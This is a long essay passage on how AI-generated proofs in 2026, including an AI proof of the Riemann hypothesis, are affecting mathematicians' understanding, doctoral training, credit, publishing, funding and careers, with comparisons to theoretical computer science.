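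Understanding AI's retelling goes too far in concluding that the subfield died, since David Gabai used foliations in the 1980s to solve well-known problems about knots. Thurston thought that many good questions remained when people left. They seem to have left because they expected him to finish everything, so a field can lose its researchers while it still has plenty of work to do.

When Thurston moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and that field grew. One man's recollection of two different subjects is weak evidence, but it suggests that the harm came less from solving problems quickly than from failing to explain the solutions.

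Bessis gives a smaller example. After leaving academia and founding a company, he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a young mathematician would write it up. He now thinks this was foolish, because claiming the result had "killed the incentive" for anyone to do so.

### Tao's argument about solving problems too early

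Terence Tao has turned this worry into a general argument. Matt Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, quotes it at length. It goes roughly like this:

1. Mathematicians pose most problems in pure mathematics because they expect the attempt to solve them to develop the field. They rarely need the answer itself.
2. The field benefits from people's efforts, including partial solutions, and from the work of digesting whatever solutions emerge.
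3. An AI that solves the problem early cuts those efforts short.
4. If nobody can see how the AI reached its solution, people also have little to digest.
5. Solving a problem in this way can therefore be "a net negative for the progress of mathematics as a whole".

Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates Tao's point. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich said that hardly anyone cares about the statement for its own sake, but that pursuing the question led to one breakthrough after another.

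In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a mistaken proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that used an extended system of numbers. He assumed that each number in it splits into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. This is often false. If we allow the square root of −5, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Ernst Kummer found a way to work around such failures, and his method grew into a large part of modern algebra. If an AI had given Lamé's contemporaries a million lines of code that proved the theorem, they would have had much less reason to study why Lamé's proof failed.

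Fermat's theorem is a favourable example, though. Ravi Vakil, speaking at the same event, called Goldbach's conjecture far less interesting because it does not belong to such a rich story. The loss from an early solution depends on how much theory people would have built on the way, which nobody can measure. The loss was probably smaller for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had already worked on for 167 years, than it would be for a good problem posed last year.

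The argument also weakens when people can read the solution. Within a week, humans used ideas from OpenAI's unit distance counterexample to settle the sum-product problem. The problem compares how many different sums and how many different products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set, including a number paired with itself. The set 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 7 sums and 9 products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that for large sets at least one of the two counts must always be nearly as large as possible, and the new work disproved this. Kontorovich thought this was the most enjoyable part of the episode and hoped for a "golden age" of learning from AI. Tao's wording allows for this, since he is most worried about solutions that arrive without full transparency.

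In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, Tao listed the reasons people do mathematical research. He said mathematicians had never needed to choose between these goals because they were "aligned". Someone who solved a hard problem also understood the subject better and strengthened the community working on it. AI can now achieve one goal at the expense of the others. Tao warned that mathematicians were "very, very close" to having a major result that a computer had verified but no human could explain. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof four months later.

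Bessis explains that the goals used to go together because a person who proved a big conjecture had usually needed to invent a new concept to do it, so the proof was good evidence of the concept. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, saw this connection fail in February 2026, when AI teams attempted ten research questions in a test called First Proof. Litt estimated that the teams had solved six to eight between them, but he found the main ideas in the AI solutions often "completely unclear". Human authors tended to invent useful objects and terms as they went along, while the models "usually just plow ahead".

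### What a conceptual proof adds

Klainerman thinks the contrast between Abel and Galois shows what a proof nobody understands leaves out. Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of degree five, and Galois then explained why. According to Klainerman, mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof but use Galois's ideas throughout the subject.

Galois studied the ways of rearranging an equation's roots and found that a formula for the roots exists only if the group of rearrangements breaks down into simple steps, each of which corresponds to taking a square root, cube root or higher root. A typical equation of degree three has three roots, which can be arranged in six ways. This group of six breaks down into steps of 2 and 3, and the formula contains square roots and cube roots. For degree four there are 24 rearrangements, which break down into steps of 2, 3,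 2 and 2, and the formula again uses only square roots and cube roots. For degree five there are 120. A step of 2 leaves a group of 60 that does not break down any further, so there is no formula.

The same idea therefore explains why some formulas exist and another does not. It can also determine whether an individual equation can be solved by radicals when Abel's theorem leaves that open. If people had only had a certificate that Abel's theorem was correct, they would have known to stop looking for a formula but learned nothing about groups.

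The example also counts against Tao's worry in one respect. Abel's answer to the famous question did not prevent the deeper theory, because Galois still had to work out how to tell the solvable equations from the others. An early answer does less damage if it leaves people with a good question to work on.

People also write proofs that explain too little. Klainerman and his colleagues wrote a series of highly technical papers, well over two thousand pages in all, proving that certain black holes are stable. He can think of "no more important goal" than a shorter, more conceptual proof that shows the essential mechanisms. If AI helped him find one, people would understand black holes better.

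### Reading the Riemann proof

Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the written version was a joke, and he apologised for it three days later. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still reported it as fact in December. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he did not want to attach "any slop writeup" to such a problem and did not think he could write anything readable. So he published only the Lean code, which he described as "full of garbage obviously", and he agreed that he should have cleaned it up.

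Many mathematicians were unhappy with this, and The Algorithmic Bridge collects some of their reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics, like the rest of science, is about the question "why?", and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing anything. Brian Conrad said it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Conrad was not a neutral observer, since he had spent months helping Alessandro Masullo with his rival proof, but Granville's complaint was similar.

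James Maynard told reporters he was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, and said it might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it. Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician who writes for the general public, does not count it as mathematics. In The Observer she compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling that mountaineering. The comparison works for people who value the process of working out a proof, but less well for the number theorists who needed the result because they had proved hundreds of theorems that depended on the hypothesis.

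Alpöge correctly predicted in his announcement that the proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", as Mowshowitz records. Within five days, Sernau's team at Anthropic had published the 76,000-line version and a longer one, of about 300,000 lines, that is meant to be easier to read. Alpöge could therefore have met much of Granville's objection by waiting a week.

Shortening the code does not explain the argument, but other people have started to explain it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini to help write an incomplete guide to the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he divides the basic argument into 15 steps, which connect the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by a very high power of some number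 but cannot be very large.

An example with whole numbers shows why that is useful. A positive whole number divisible by 2^*k* must be at least 2^*k*. If a separate argument shows that the number is below 1,000, *k* can be at most 9, because 2^10 is 1,024. The limit on the number's size therefore limits how many times it can be divided by 2. In the Riemann proof, the same kind of conflict between divisibility and size leads to the estimates needed for the hypothesis.

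There are also two much longer accounts in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and another, by Bartosz Naskręcki, of 1,155. AI did much of the writing, and nobody has fully reviewed either yet. Abhishek Saha had predicted that mathematicians working together could get a readable version below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000 (HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*). If these drafts are sound, they are already close to his lower figure.

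On 29 November, Axiom Math, the company that makes AxiomProver, announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles, but the code assumes three outside theorems without proving them, and someone still has to confirm that they match the published versions. Mathematicians often judge whether people understand a proof by whether they can use it for something new. This test is no longer reliable, because an AI company may be able to extend a proof that hardly anyone understands.

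### Would a complete library be enough?

Litt is more optimistic than his report on First Proof might suggest. In his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, he imagined a library that contained a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who could lead visitors to any answer and explain it. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and would start asking questions at once. They would still have nearly all of their job to do, because they would work until they understood the answers.

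This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI could "finish" mathematics. But Litt's library has excellent guides, which AI companies have not yet supplied. When OpenAI released its October manuscripts, Klainerman complained that they came with little explanation of the main new ideas or of how they built on earlier work. Thurston's story also casts some doubt on Litt's prediction. Foliation theorists had access to new theorems and to Thurston, who had proved them, and many still chose to work on something else.

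Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, expects people to keep up with AI's mathematics. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, he points out that universities routinely teach undergraduates general relativity and quantum mechanics, which took some of the best minds in history to develop. Our brains have hardly changed since we lived in caves, but we can learn these theories because we have invented abstractions that compress what earlier generations learned. Barak expects AI to compress its own findings for us in the same way. We might not follow every step of a proof, just as we don't check a computer's multiplication of two large numbers.

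Barak's history is right, but people made the abstractions in every case he mentions. Galois's group is one such abstraction, and there is little evidence so far that AI can invent one. Barak's comparison with multiplication is also too simple. We can skip the steps in multiplication because we know what it is and why the method works. For the Riemann proof, mathematicians are missing some of the reasons as well as the steps.

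AI already helps explain mathematics that people have worked out. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that he once had to read a 500-page textbook to find out whether a technique was relevant to his work. AI now directs him to the parts he needs, and he feels more motivated to read them. Baker says that AI has helped him better understand ideas that interest him, and he considers such understanding the purpose of research. Rubinstein's guide suggests that the same tools can help explain an AI's own proofs. The draft explanations may contain mistakes, though, because Lean checks only the code and nobody has an equally reliable test for an explanation.

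### Which losses could last

The Riemann proof will probably not stay obscure for long. It is the most famous result in mathematics, several groups are competing to explain it, and a checked proof gives them something definite to explain. People can also live with a proof they find unsatisfying. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to show that four colours are enough for any map, checking far more cases than anyone could by hand. Mathematicians argued about whether to accept the proof, but its field, graph theory, kept growing.

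Less famous results are in more danger of never being understood. If two specialists each spent a month digesting each of the 372 families of papers in the October release, it would take 62 years of work. Sixty-two mathematicians could do that in a year, so the profession could probably cope with one such release, but not with one every month. OpenAI has said there will be more. Mathematicians also have little reason to do this work. Bessis says they give the best jobs to the people who prove the hardest theorems, and he quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". If that does not change, many AI proofs may never be read, and Timothy Gowers fears a vast literature that no community of experts understands.

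A field that people have left is also hard to revive, because much of what its members know is not in their papers. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal for work on the mathematics of physical systems, has said that OpenAI's October release "annihilated" his field. It will take several years to find out whether people leave it. Thurston's colleagues did leave theirs, but Gabai's later work shows that others can return when they see a new use for the ideas.

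People may never invent the theories they would have developed while trying to solve the problem themselves. AI companies could reduce this loss by publishing the failed attempts along with the proof, since failed attempts can also be useful. Lamé's mistake, for example, did more for mathematics than many correct theorems. Anthropic published some of the failed attempts behind Claude's August result on the zeros, but Alpöge has not done so for the full hypothesis.

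Better explanations would do little for Josephine Yu, a colleague of Baker's. When she reads a paper, she marvels at the people who thought of the ideas, and her own research feels to her like a conversation with people from earlier centuries, which she expects machines to dominate from now on. She compares AI mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band, which she would not buy, although she understands that many people would. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, told Quanta Magazine's audience that he saw no reason why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting. For mathematicians like him, a clear explanation of the Riemann proof might be enough.

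## What happens to mathematicians?

Even mathematicians who would gladly learn from a machine need an income. Most research mathematicians work for universities, which expect them to teach, supervise doctoral students and publish, and AI is changing some of these duties faster than others. In August 2026, leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to discuss what would be left for people to do once AI was superhuman at mathematics, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026).

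### Research

When Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at their international congress in July, they most often mentioned using AI to learn techniques from unfamiliar fields. Some had also given it part of a problem. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, for example, needed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules) with special properties, and ChatGPT constructed one. Vasiliy Neckrasov, the Brandeis graduate student, used AI more than anyone else in the group. He pays $200 a month for Codex, which searches the literature, fills gaps in his proofs and reviews his drafts. But he chooses the project and methods himself, and wants AI to "help me to process my own ideas faster, rather than replace my own ideas".

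That division of labour became harder to maintain within weeks. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who works on combinatorics and theoretical computer science at Oxford, did not believe that AI could solve major problems until she saw it happen at the end of July. By late September, she reports, a model could solve some difficult problems, including a few she had tried and failed to solve, from a single prompt to keep trying, check its results, and produce a Lean proof and a paper. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) says she now asks potential co-authors whether they plan to send the research question itself to a language model, and doesn't join the project if they do.

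In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Timothy Gowers describes two occasions when a model solved a problem he had thought hard about. He was pleased to see the problems solved, but compares the experience to having the rug pulled out from under his feet. He doubts that mathematicians' loss of enjoyment is a good reason to resist AI. Resisting it would mean asking everyone to wait for answers because a tiny fraction of people love taking much longer to find them. Goldberg says that mathematicians with permanent jobs have no problem, since they can keep working towards understanding. People who are still trying to get those jobs are in more trouble.

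### Doctoral training

Supervisors often start new doctoral students on open problems that look fairly easy. Papers that introduce a new idea are a good source of such problems, because they raise more questions than their authors have time to answer. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, May 2026) describes what happened when Gowers gave the model some questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson.

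Like the sum-product problem, these questions count the different sums that pairs of numbers in a set can make, including a number added to itself. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 gives ten, the most possible for four numbers, and so does 1, 2, 5, 7, which fits into a smaller range. Nathanson had shown that sets of *k* numbers below 2^*k* can produce every possible number of sums, and he asked whether a smaller range would be enough. ChatGPT took 17 minutes to show that a range proportional to *k*² is enough. For 20 numbers, 2^*k* is more than a million and *k*² is 400. ChatGPT's proof replaced the powers of 2 in Nathanson's argument with a more tightly packed set.

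Gowers then asked about sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already found a sufficient range, but it grew exponentially with *k*. ChatGPT reduced it to a fixed power of *k* in under two hours. Rajagopal said he would be very proud to have come up with ChatGPT's main idea after a week or two of thought. Gowers, who had contributed no mathematics, thought the result would make a reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD thesis.

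If AI can solve such problems, supervisors can no longer use them to introduce students to research. A beginner used to need a result that nobody had proved and that somebody found interesting. Now it also has to be one that a language model can't prove. Gowers points out that students can use the models too, so they only need to prove something with AI that AI can't prove alone. In May he thought this was possible, because models made useful contributions to his own work but did not produce decisive ideas.

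It has probably become harder since then, because OpenAI says a single prompt was enough for most of its October results. Goldberg wrote in September that next month's model could probably do in minutes whatever a student could do in four years. A student who started in autumn 2026 will finish in 2029 at the earliest and cannot know what models will be able to do by then. Gowers says his conclusion may not apply outside combinatorics, which is unusually focused on solving problems. In other fields, people start with a set of ideas and see where they lead, and he isn't sure how good AI would be at judging which observations are interesting.

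Students could still practise on problems that AI can solve, just as children learn arithmetic even though calculators exist. Gowers thinks this would be worthwhile, because people who have solved hard problems themselves will be better at solving problems with AI. However, this practice would not get students a doctorate, which requires original work, or help them much in getting a university job, because universities hire people largely for the open problems they have solved.

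AI also makes it easier to skip the practice. Klainerman notes that students usually begin by understanding and extending other people's work, and that they can now have AI do much of this and get results without becoming independent. Tarik Aougab, a mathematician who wrote a guide for graduate students, has heard from some whose advisers tell them to stop learning mathematics in the old way. In *Navigating the AI Crisis*, Aougab (2026) calls this as misguided as it would have been to stop teaching integration when the program Mathematica came out.

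According to Computational Complexity's *Centaur Math* (2026), new doctoral students used to ask how they could compete with famous researchers such as Avi Wigderson. The answer was that Wigderson has limited time, so a student can work on problems he hasn't got round to, but that answer doesn't apply to Claude or ChatGPT.

Goldberg says that many young people are leaving the field, and Klainerman says that many wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense. Neither gives figures, and both are describing a few months when many people were alarmed. But universities are taking the problem seriously. In September, Harvard held a two-day, invitation-only meeting on doctoral training (Harvard CMSA, *CMSA Summit on PhD math education in the age of AI*, 2026).

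Gowers worries most about what happens if too few people become experts. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and it would take decades to revive the subject. He thinks AI could have a similar effect within a decade or two, by removing people's motivation to spend years becoming experts.

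Such a loss would be hard to notice at first. A mathematician who is 35 now may work for another 30 years, so seminars and journals could look healthy long after students stopped arriving. Goldberg expects AI to dominate mathematics for about 20 years as it solves the problems within its reach. After that, she thinks, the world will again need people with new ideas, and there will be none if universities have stopped training them. Her belief that AI will never have such ideas is only a guess. But if there is a fair chance she is right, it makes sense to keep training some mathematicians, because a lost generation of experts would take decades to replace.

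### Teaching

Baker points out that most universities employ a lot of mathematicians because a lot of undergraduates take mathematics classes. Demand for teaching could therefore keep many of them employed even if the value of their research fell. Baker expects good teaching and clear exposition to count for more than they do now.

Teaching has to change too. Written homework has become poor evidence of what a student knows, and the Harvard Mathematics Department's *With college math stuck in the 20th century, work begins* reports that many students spend hours on problems their phones could solve instantly. About 60 educators met at Harvard in May to plan a reform of undergraduate mathematics in the United States, and TPSE Math's *Modernizing Undergraduate Math Summit* (2026) sets out their shared vision.

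Baker argues that the people who devote their lives to studying mathematics will teach it best. This is plausible for advanced courses but less so for introductory calculus, which many universities already give to staff who do no research. Undergraduate teaching may therefore save jobs in mathematics departments but not the research time that came with them.

### Credit and secrecy

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who said OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field, gave an interview a week later titled "The Strip Mining of Mathematical Proofs". Klainerman takes the title to mean that companies extract finished results from a community's ideas without sustaining the community. He also reports Duminil-Copin's warning that mathematicians will stop sharing ideas openly if they fear companies will use those ideas to claim results.

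Suppose a mathematician presents a promising strategy at a seminar and says she needs another year to fill two gaps. Somebody in the audience gives the strategy to a model, and a complete proof appears within a week. Mathematicians usually give most of the credit to whoever finishes a proof, so she would have been better off keeping quiet. If everyone draws that conclusion, researchers will hear about ideas only after their colleagues have finished working on them, and students will have fewer unfinished projects to join.

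Gowers suspects that mathematicians will eventually stop caring who owns a theorem, and points out that nobody minds that astronomers don't name stars after themselves. If one person gets a language model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another studies the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it, he thinks most of the credit should go to the person who explained it. If mathematicians accepted this, the woman at the seminar would lose much less. But Gowers also asks why a future model wouldn't write better explanations than people do, perhaps a textbook for each reader. And people looking for a job this year will face hiring committees that still count theorems.

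Those committees are also losing their main source of evidence. In late September a journal asked a mathematician for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author, and he began to suspect that AI had written the whole thing. A note at the end disclosed some help from AI but not how much. He did not feel deceived and had no reason to think the paper was wrong, yet it bothered him. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026), he and his coauthor conclude that a paper used to be evidence that its author had understood something, and that AI has broken this link. If one person writes a paper unaided and another gets exactly the same text from a model, the theorems are equally good, but a hiring committee would learn about the author's ability from only one of the papers and could not tell which.

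### Publishing

Most mathematicians publish their work first on arXiv, a free server that also serves physics, computer science and other fields. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of papers that arXiv received in September of three different years, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) adds a figure for October 2026:

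| Month | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | about 42,000 |

The monthly total of arXiv papers took about eight years to double and then doubled again in two. The September papers generated almost 9,000 support requests for arXiv's staff and moderators, many of whom are volunteers. These figures cover all subjects, so they do not show how fast mathematics is growing. Boboris says only that AI is helping to drive the increase.

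In July arXiv warned authors that it could suspend them for a year for submitting unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). On 1 October it limited everyone to two papers a month, calling this a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out what is reasonable for people who use AI. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors. So five people who write together could take turns and post ten papers a month. Submissions rose again in October despite the cap, though they might have risen faster without it.

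Journals can't keep up either. Goldberg says they are at breaking point, and Klainerman fears that important ideas will disappear among papers that few people have time to read. Gowers, a long-standing critic of journals, would welcome the collapse of the present system. Since nearly everyone reads papers on arXiv, he thinks journals add only a little prestige. But universities use that prestige to decide whom to hire and promote, so they would need a replacement.

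Journals also have to decide what to do with papers that AI largely produced. Baker sits on several editorial boards and sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it came from AI. Goldberg thinks they should reject any paper that credits AI with a major contribution, although she admits this gives authors a reason to lie. Baker's rule is more workable because editors can't check who did the work. But, as he says, it leaves hiring and prize committees to find out what the author contributed.

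### Funding

Governments can also use AI to argue for spending less on mathematicians. Understanding AI describes a recent White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Aougab wrote in September that the Trump administration had announced that it intended to move more money from universities to private AI development. These are signs of what the government wants, but they don't show how much money mathematics departments have lost.

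The usual argument for funding mathematicians is that their discoveries are useful. Hadari and Koberda argue that each generation should pass on to the next the ability to take part in mathematics, a reason that would hold even if AI made all the discoveries. Goldberg wants to preserve "at least a small set" of pure mathematicians with the necessary skills. A government could accept both arguments and still fund far fewer mathematicians than it does now.

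### Rival forecasts

Jacob Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI's safety team at a press conference on 23 July. The next day he told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity from his Fields Medal to steer others into AI safety. When a high-school reporter at the press conference asked what anxious students should do, he advised them to keep learning and to engage with AI. He said of the profession, "I don't think it'll exist the way it exists right now."

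Klainerman calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible, partly because they demoralise young mathematicians. But a demoralising forecast can still be right, and if it is, students choosing a career need to hear it. Klainerman's objection to the forecast's certainty is stronger, because the forecast depends on AI learning to build theories.

Yu Deng told the same press conference that AI would help mathematicians instead of replacing them, and that the joy of studying mathematics would not change. History supports his view. In his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, Jordan Ellenberg noted that computers had already taken over many calculations that once counted as research, and that mathematicians had stayed just ahead of them. If machines took over more of their work, he wrote, mathematicians would reclassify it as computation. He made an exception for machines that surpassed human mental powers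 altogether.

Each of those earlier programs did a narrow job, and people could move on to work that no program did. Recent predictions that some kind of work is safe have not held up for long. In February 2026 Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026) quoted him and warned that this could change quickly, since AI had not yet proved a new theorem just a few months earlier. People still dispute whether AI has had such an idea since then, but it has done much that mathematicians would have called research in February.

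David Bessis sees no possibility that the old way of doing mathematics will survive, but expects "something will emerge" because people will still want to understand the world. Baker thinks some mathematicians will manage AI systems, which will be more like running a laboratory, and others will digest and explain what AI discovers, which will be closer to the humanities.

Even Deng expects the way people study mathematics to change. He and Tsimerman disagree mainly about whether AI will learn to supply the new theories. But Deng's forecast is also bad news for beginners, because he expects AI to take over the technical details, the part of research that students have always learned on.

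### Would mathematics survive like chess?

Baker expects people to keep doing mathematics for the same reason they still play chess, even though computers play better. Professional chess has survived Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion. Sponsors and organisers pay the best players because audiences enjoy watching people compete, and many other players earn money by giving lessons. Stronger machines did not take away what these customers were buying, because hardly anyone was paying for the moves themselves, which have no use outside the game.

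Governments fund mathematicians' research partly because theorems turn out to be useful, and an engineer who needs a theorem doesn't care whether a person or a machine proved it. In this respect mathematicians are like the clerks who did calculations by hand for observatories and armies, whose occupation disappeared when electronic computers arrived. Few people would pay to watch a mathematician think about a problem for five years. Teaching is different, since students may want to learn from a person even if a machine knows more.

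Chess tournaments also ban help from computers, so a win still shows how good the player is. Mathematics has no such rule for research papers, and one would be hard to enforce on people who work at home for months.

Even if mathematics survived as chess has, it could still lose most of its jobs, because far more people play chess for pleasure than for a living. Aougab does not think the profession has to exist for its own sake. He could accept its end if something like a universal basic income gave everyone time to think about mathematics, but he fears a future in which even fewer people have that time than today.

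### Remedies that keep AI in use

Some mathematicians refuse to use AI, but most of the proposals assume that people will keep using it. The one with the most support is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands and appeared on 2 June. It has 4,445 signatures and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union and the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society. Its working group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for what they publish, and try to find the human sources that AI leaves out. The group also calls for public research laboratories independent of industry, and legal help for mathematicians who negotiate with companies.

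Gowers attended the conference but did not sign. He agrees with most of the recommendations, but not with the principle that credit should always belong to humans. No human has received credit for OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, and he thinks none should. He also questions the demand that companies ask for consent before training on papers. Nearly all papers are already public on arXiv, and mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their work.

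The Leiden Declaration is voluntary, and its working group admits that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. On 1 August OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people with such concerns, including signers, according to the declaration's news page. Two months later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. In September, 25 Fields medallists signed a letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Goldberg thinks explains the problem well but offers no solution. Mathematicians have much more power over theses, journals and appointments, which they largely control.

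Klainerman proposes an academic AI consortium that would bring together the US National Science Foundation, American universities and private funders such as the Simons Foundation. It would give researchers powerful models with an enforceable guarantee that nobody will train on their unpublished ideas or pass them on. It could negotiate protected access to commercial models, run models itself, or pay for new ones. Such a guarantee might have prevented the argument over whether OpenAI benefited from Tristan Buckmaster's drafts. It would not protect an idea that spreads after a mathematician presents it in a seminar. The consortium would also struggle to match the strongest models, which companies often keep to themselves for months.

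For students, Klainerman recommends more oral examinations. Suppose a student hands in a correct proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. An examiner can ask what happens with two odd numbers. A student who understood the proof will write them as 2*j* + 1 and 2*k* + 1, add them to get 2(*j* + *k* + 1), and see that the sum is also even. A student who copied it may be stuck. However, oral examinations take a lot of time. Examining 200 students for 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours.

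Goldberg wants universities to hire in a similar way, by judging how well candidates explain mathematics in lectures and interviews. Her department gets many hundreds of applications for each post and can't interview everyone, so she suggests asking applicants to describe their main ideas and limiting the number of papers that count. But interviews are biased towards people who speak confidently.

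She also proposes a separate section of arXiv for AI proofs, each with a Lean certificate, where people could add commentary and clearer explanations. This would give Gowers's explainer an obvious place to publish, but the explainer would still need a hiring committee that counts explaining someone else's theorem as research.

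## What does it mean for AI scientists and for human researchers?

AI has transformed mathematics first because a computer can check a proof. In most other fields, researchers have to test ideas against the world, which usually takes longer. According to the website Defector, AI is likely to be most disruptive in fields that rely on deduction and least in those that rely on experiment, because "wet labs don't lie". If so, superhuman mathematical reasoning gives an AI scientist only one of the abilities it needs, since it also has to choose and test hypotheses.

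### Theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists use proofs to work out how many steps a task needs. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose cables between four towns would cost 1 from A to B, 2 from B to C, 3 from A to C, 4 from C to D and 5 from B to D. If you take the cheapest remaining cable each time and skip any that would complete a loop, you connect the towns for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

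That method sorts the cables by price first, so doubling the number of cables slightly more than doubles the work. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe faster methods. In 1995 researchers found one that takes linear time, meaning that twice as many cables take twice as long, but it relies on random choices. Bernard Chazelle's method of 2000 makes no random choices, but it is slower than linear time by a factor that never exceeds about 4 for any network that could physically exist. The new algorithm removes that factor. This will make little practical difference, but whether the factor could be removed had been an open question for decades.

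The notes also mention a 2002 algorithm by Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran. They proved that no method based on comparing costs could be faster than theirs by more than a constant factor, but they did not know how fast it was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, theirs runs in linear time.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researchers checked its argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

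Other researchers that month used AI for much less. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) used four models for help with writing, and *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026) used two to check results and draft text. In mathematical physics, *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) had its main ideas by February without AI, and later used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to prove seven lemmas and propositions. Readers have to trust these accounts of AI use, because a finished proof does not show who thought of it.

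Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes how quickly all this became ordinary. With help from AI, Yupan Liu had just proved that when a quantum computer checks the answers of a more powerful but untrustworthy machine, two messages between them are as good as three or more. Aaronson thinks this would have been one of the field's top results in 2025, but within days he had to remind himself that it had happened.

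Larger results had made him forget it. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that theorists had treated since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a very large table quickly. The proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. A day later OpenAI proved that 9/4, the exponent of its October method for multiplying matrices, is the lowest possible. Many experts had expected the lowest exponent to be 2.

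The matrix paper also contained a theorem that OpenAI had not announced. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the paper, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. The theorem shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the list does. For comparable problems, nobody had proved more than growth in proportion to the list's length. The published Lean code does not fully cover this theorem. Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

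People were still useful here because they recognised what mattered in a long and badly written proof. That advantage may not last, since a company could tell another model to search each new paper for unexpected consequences.

OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture answered the question Moshkovitz had worked on for most of her career. She told Aaronson, who quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that the proof read like something "written by someone who's on psychedelics" and that she could not get through it without AI. But she could also imagine a field that is "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, because AI would help to check them and carry them out.

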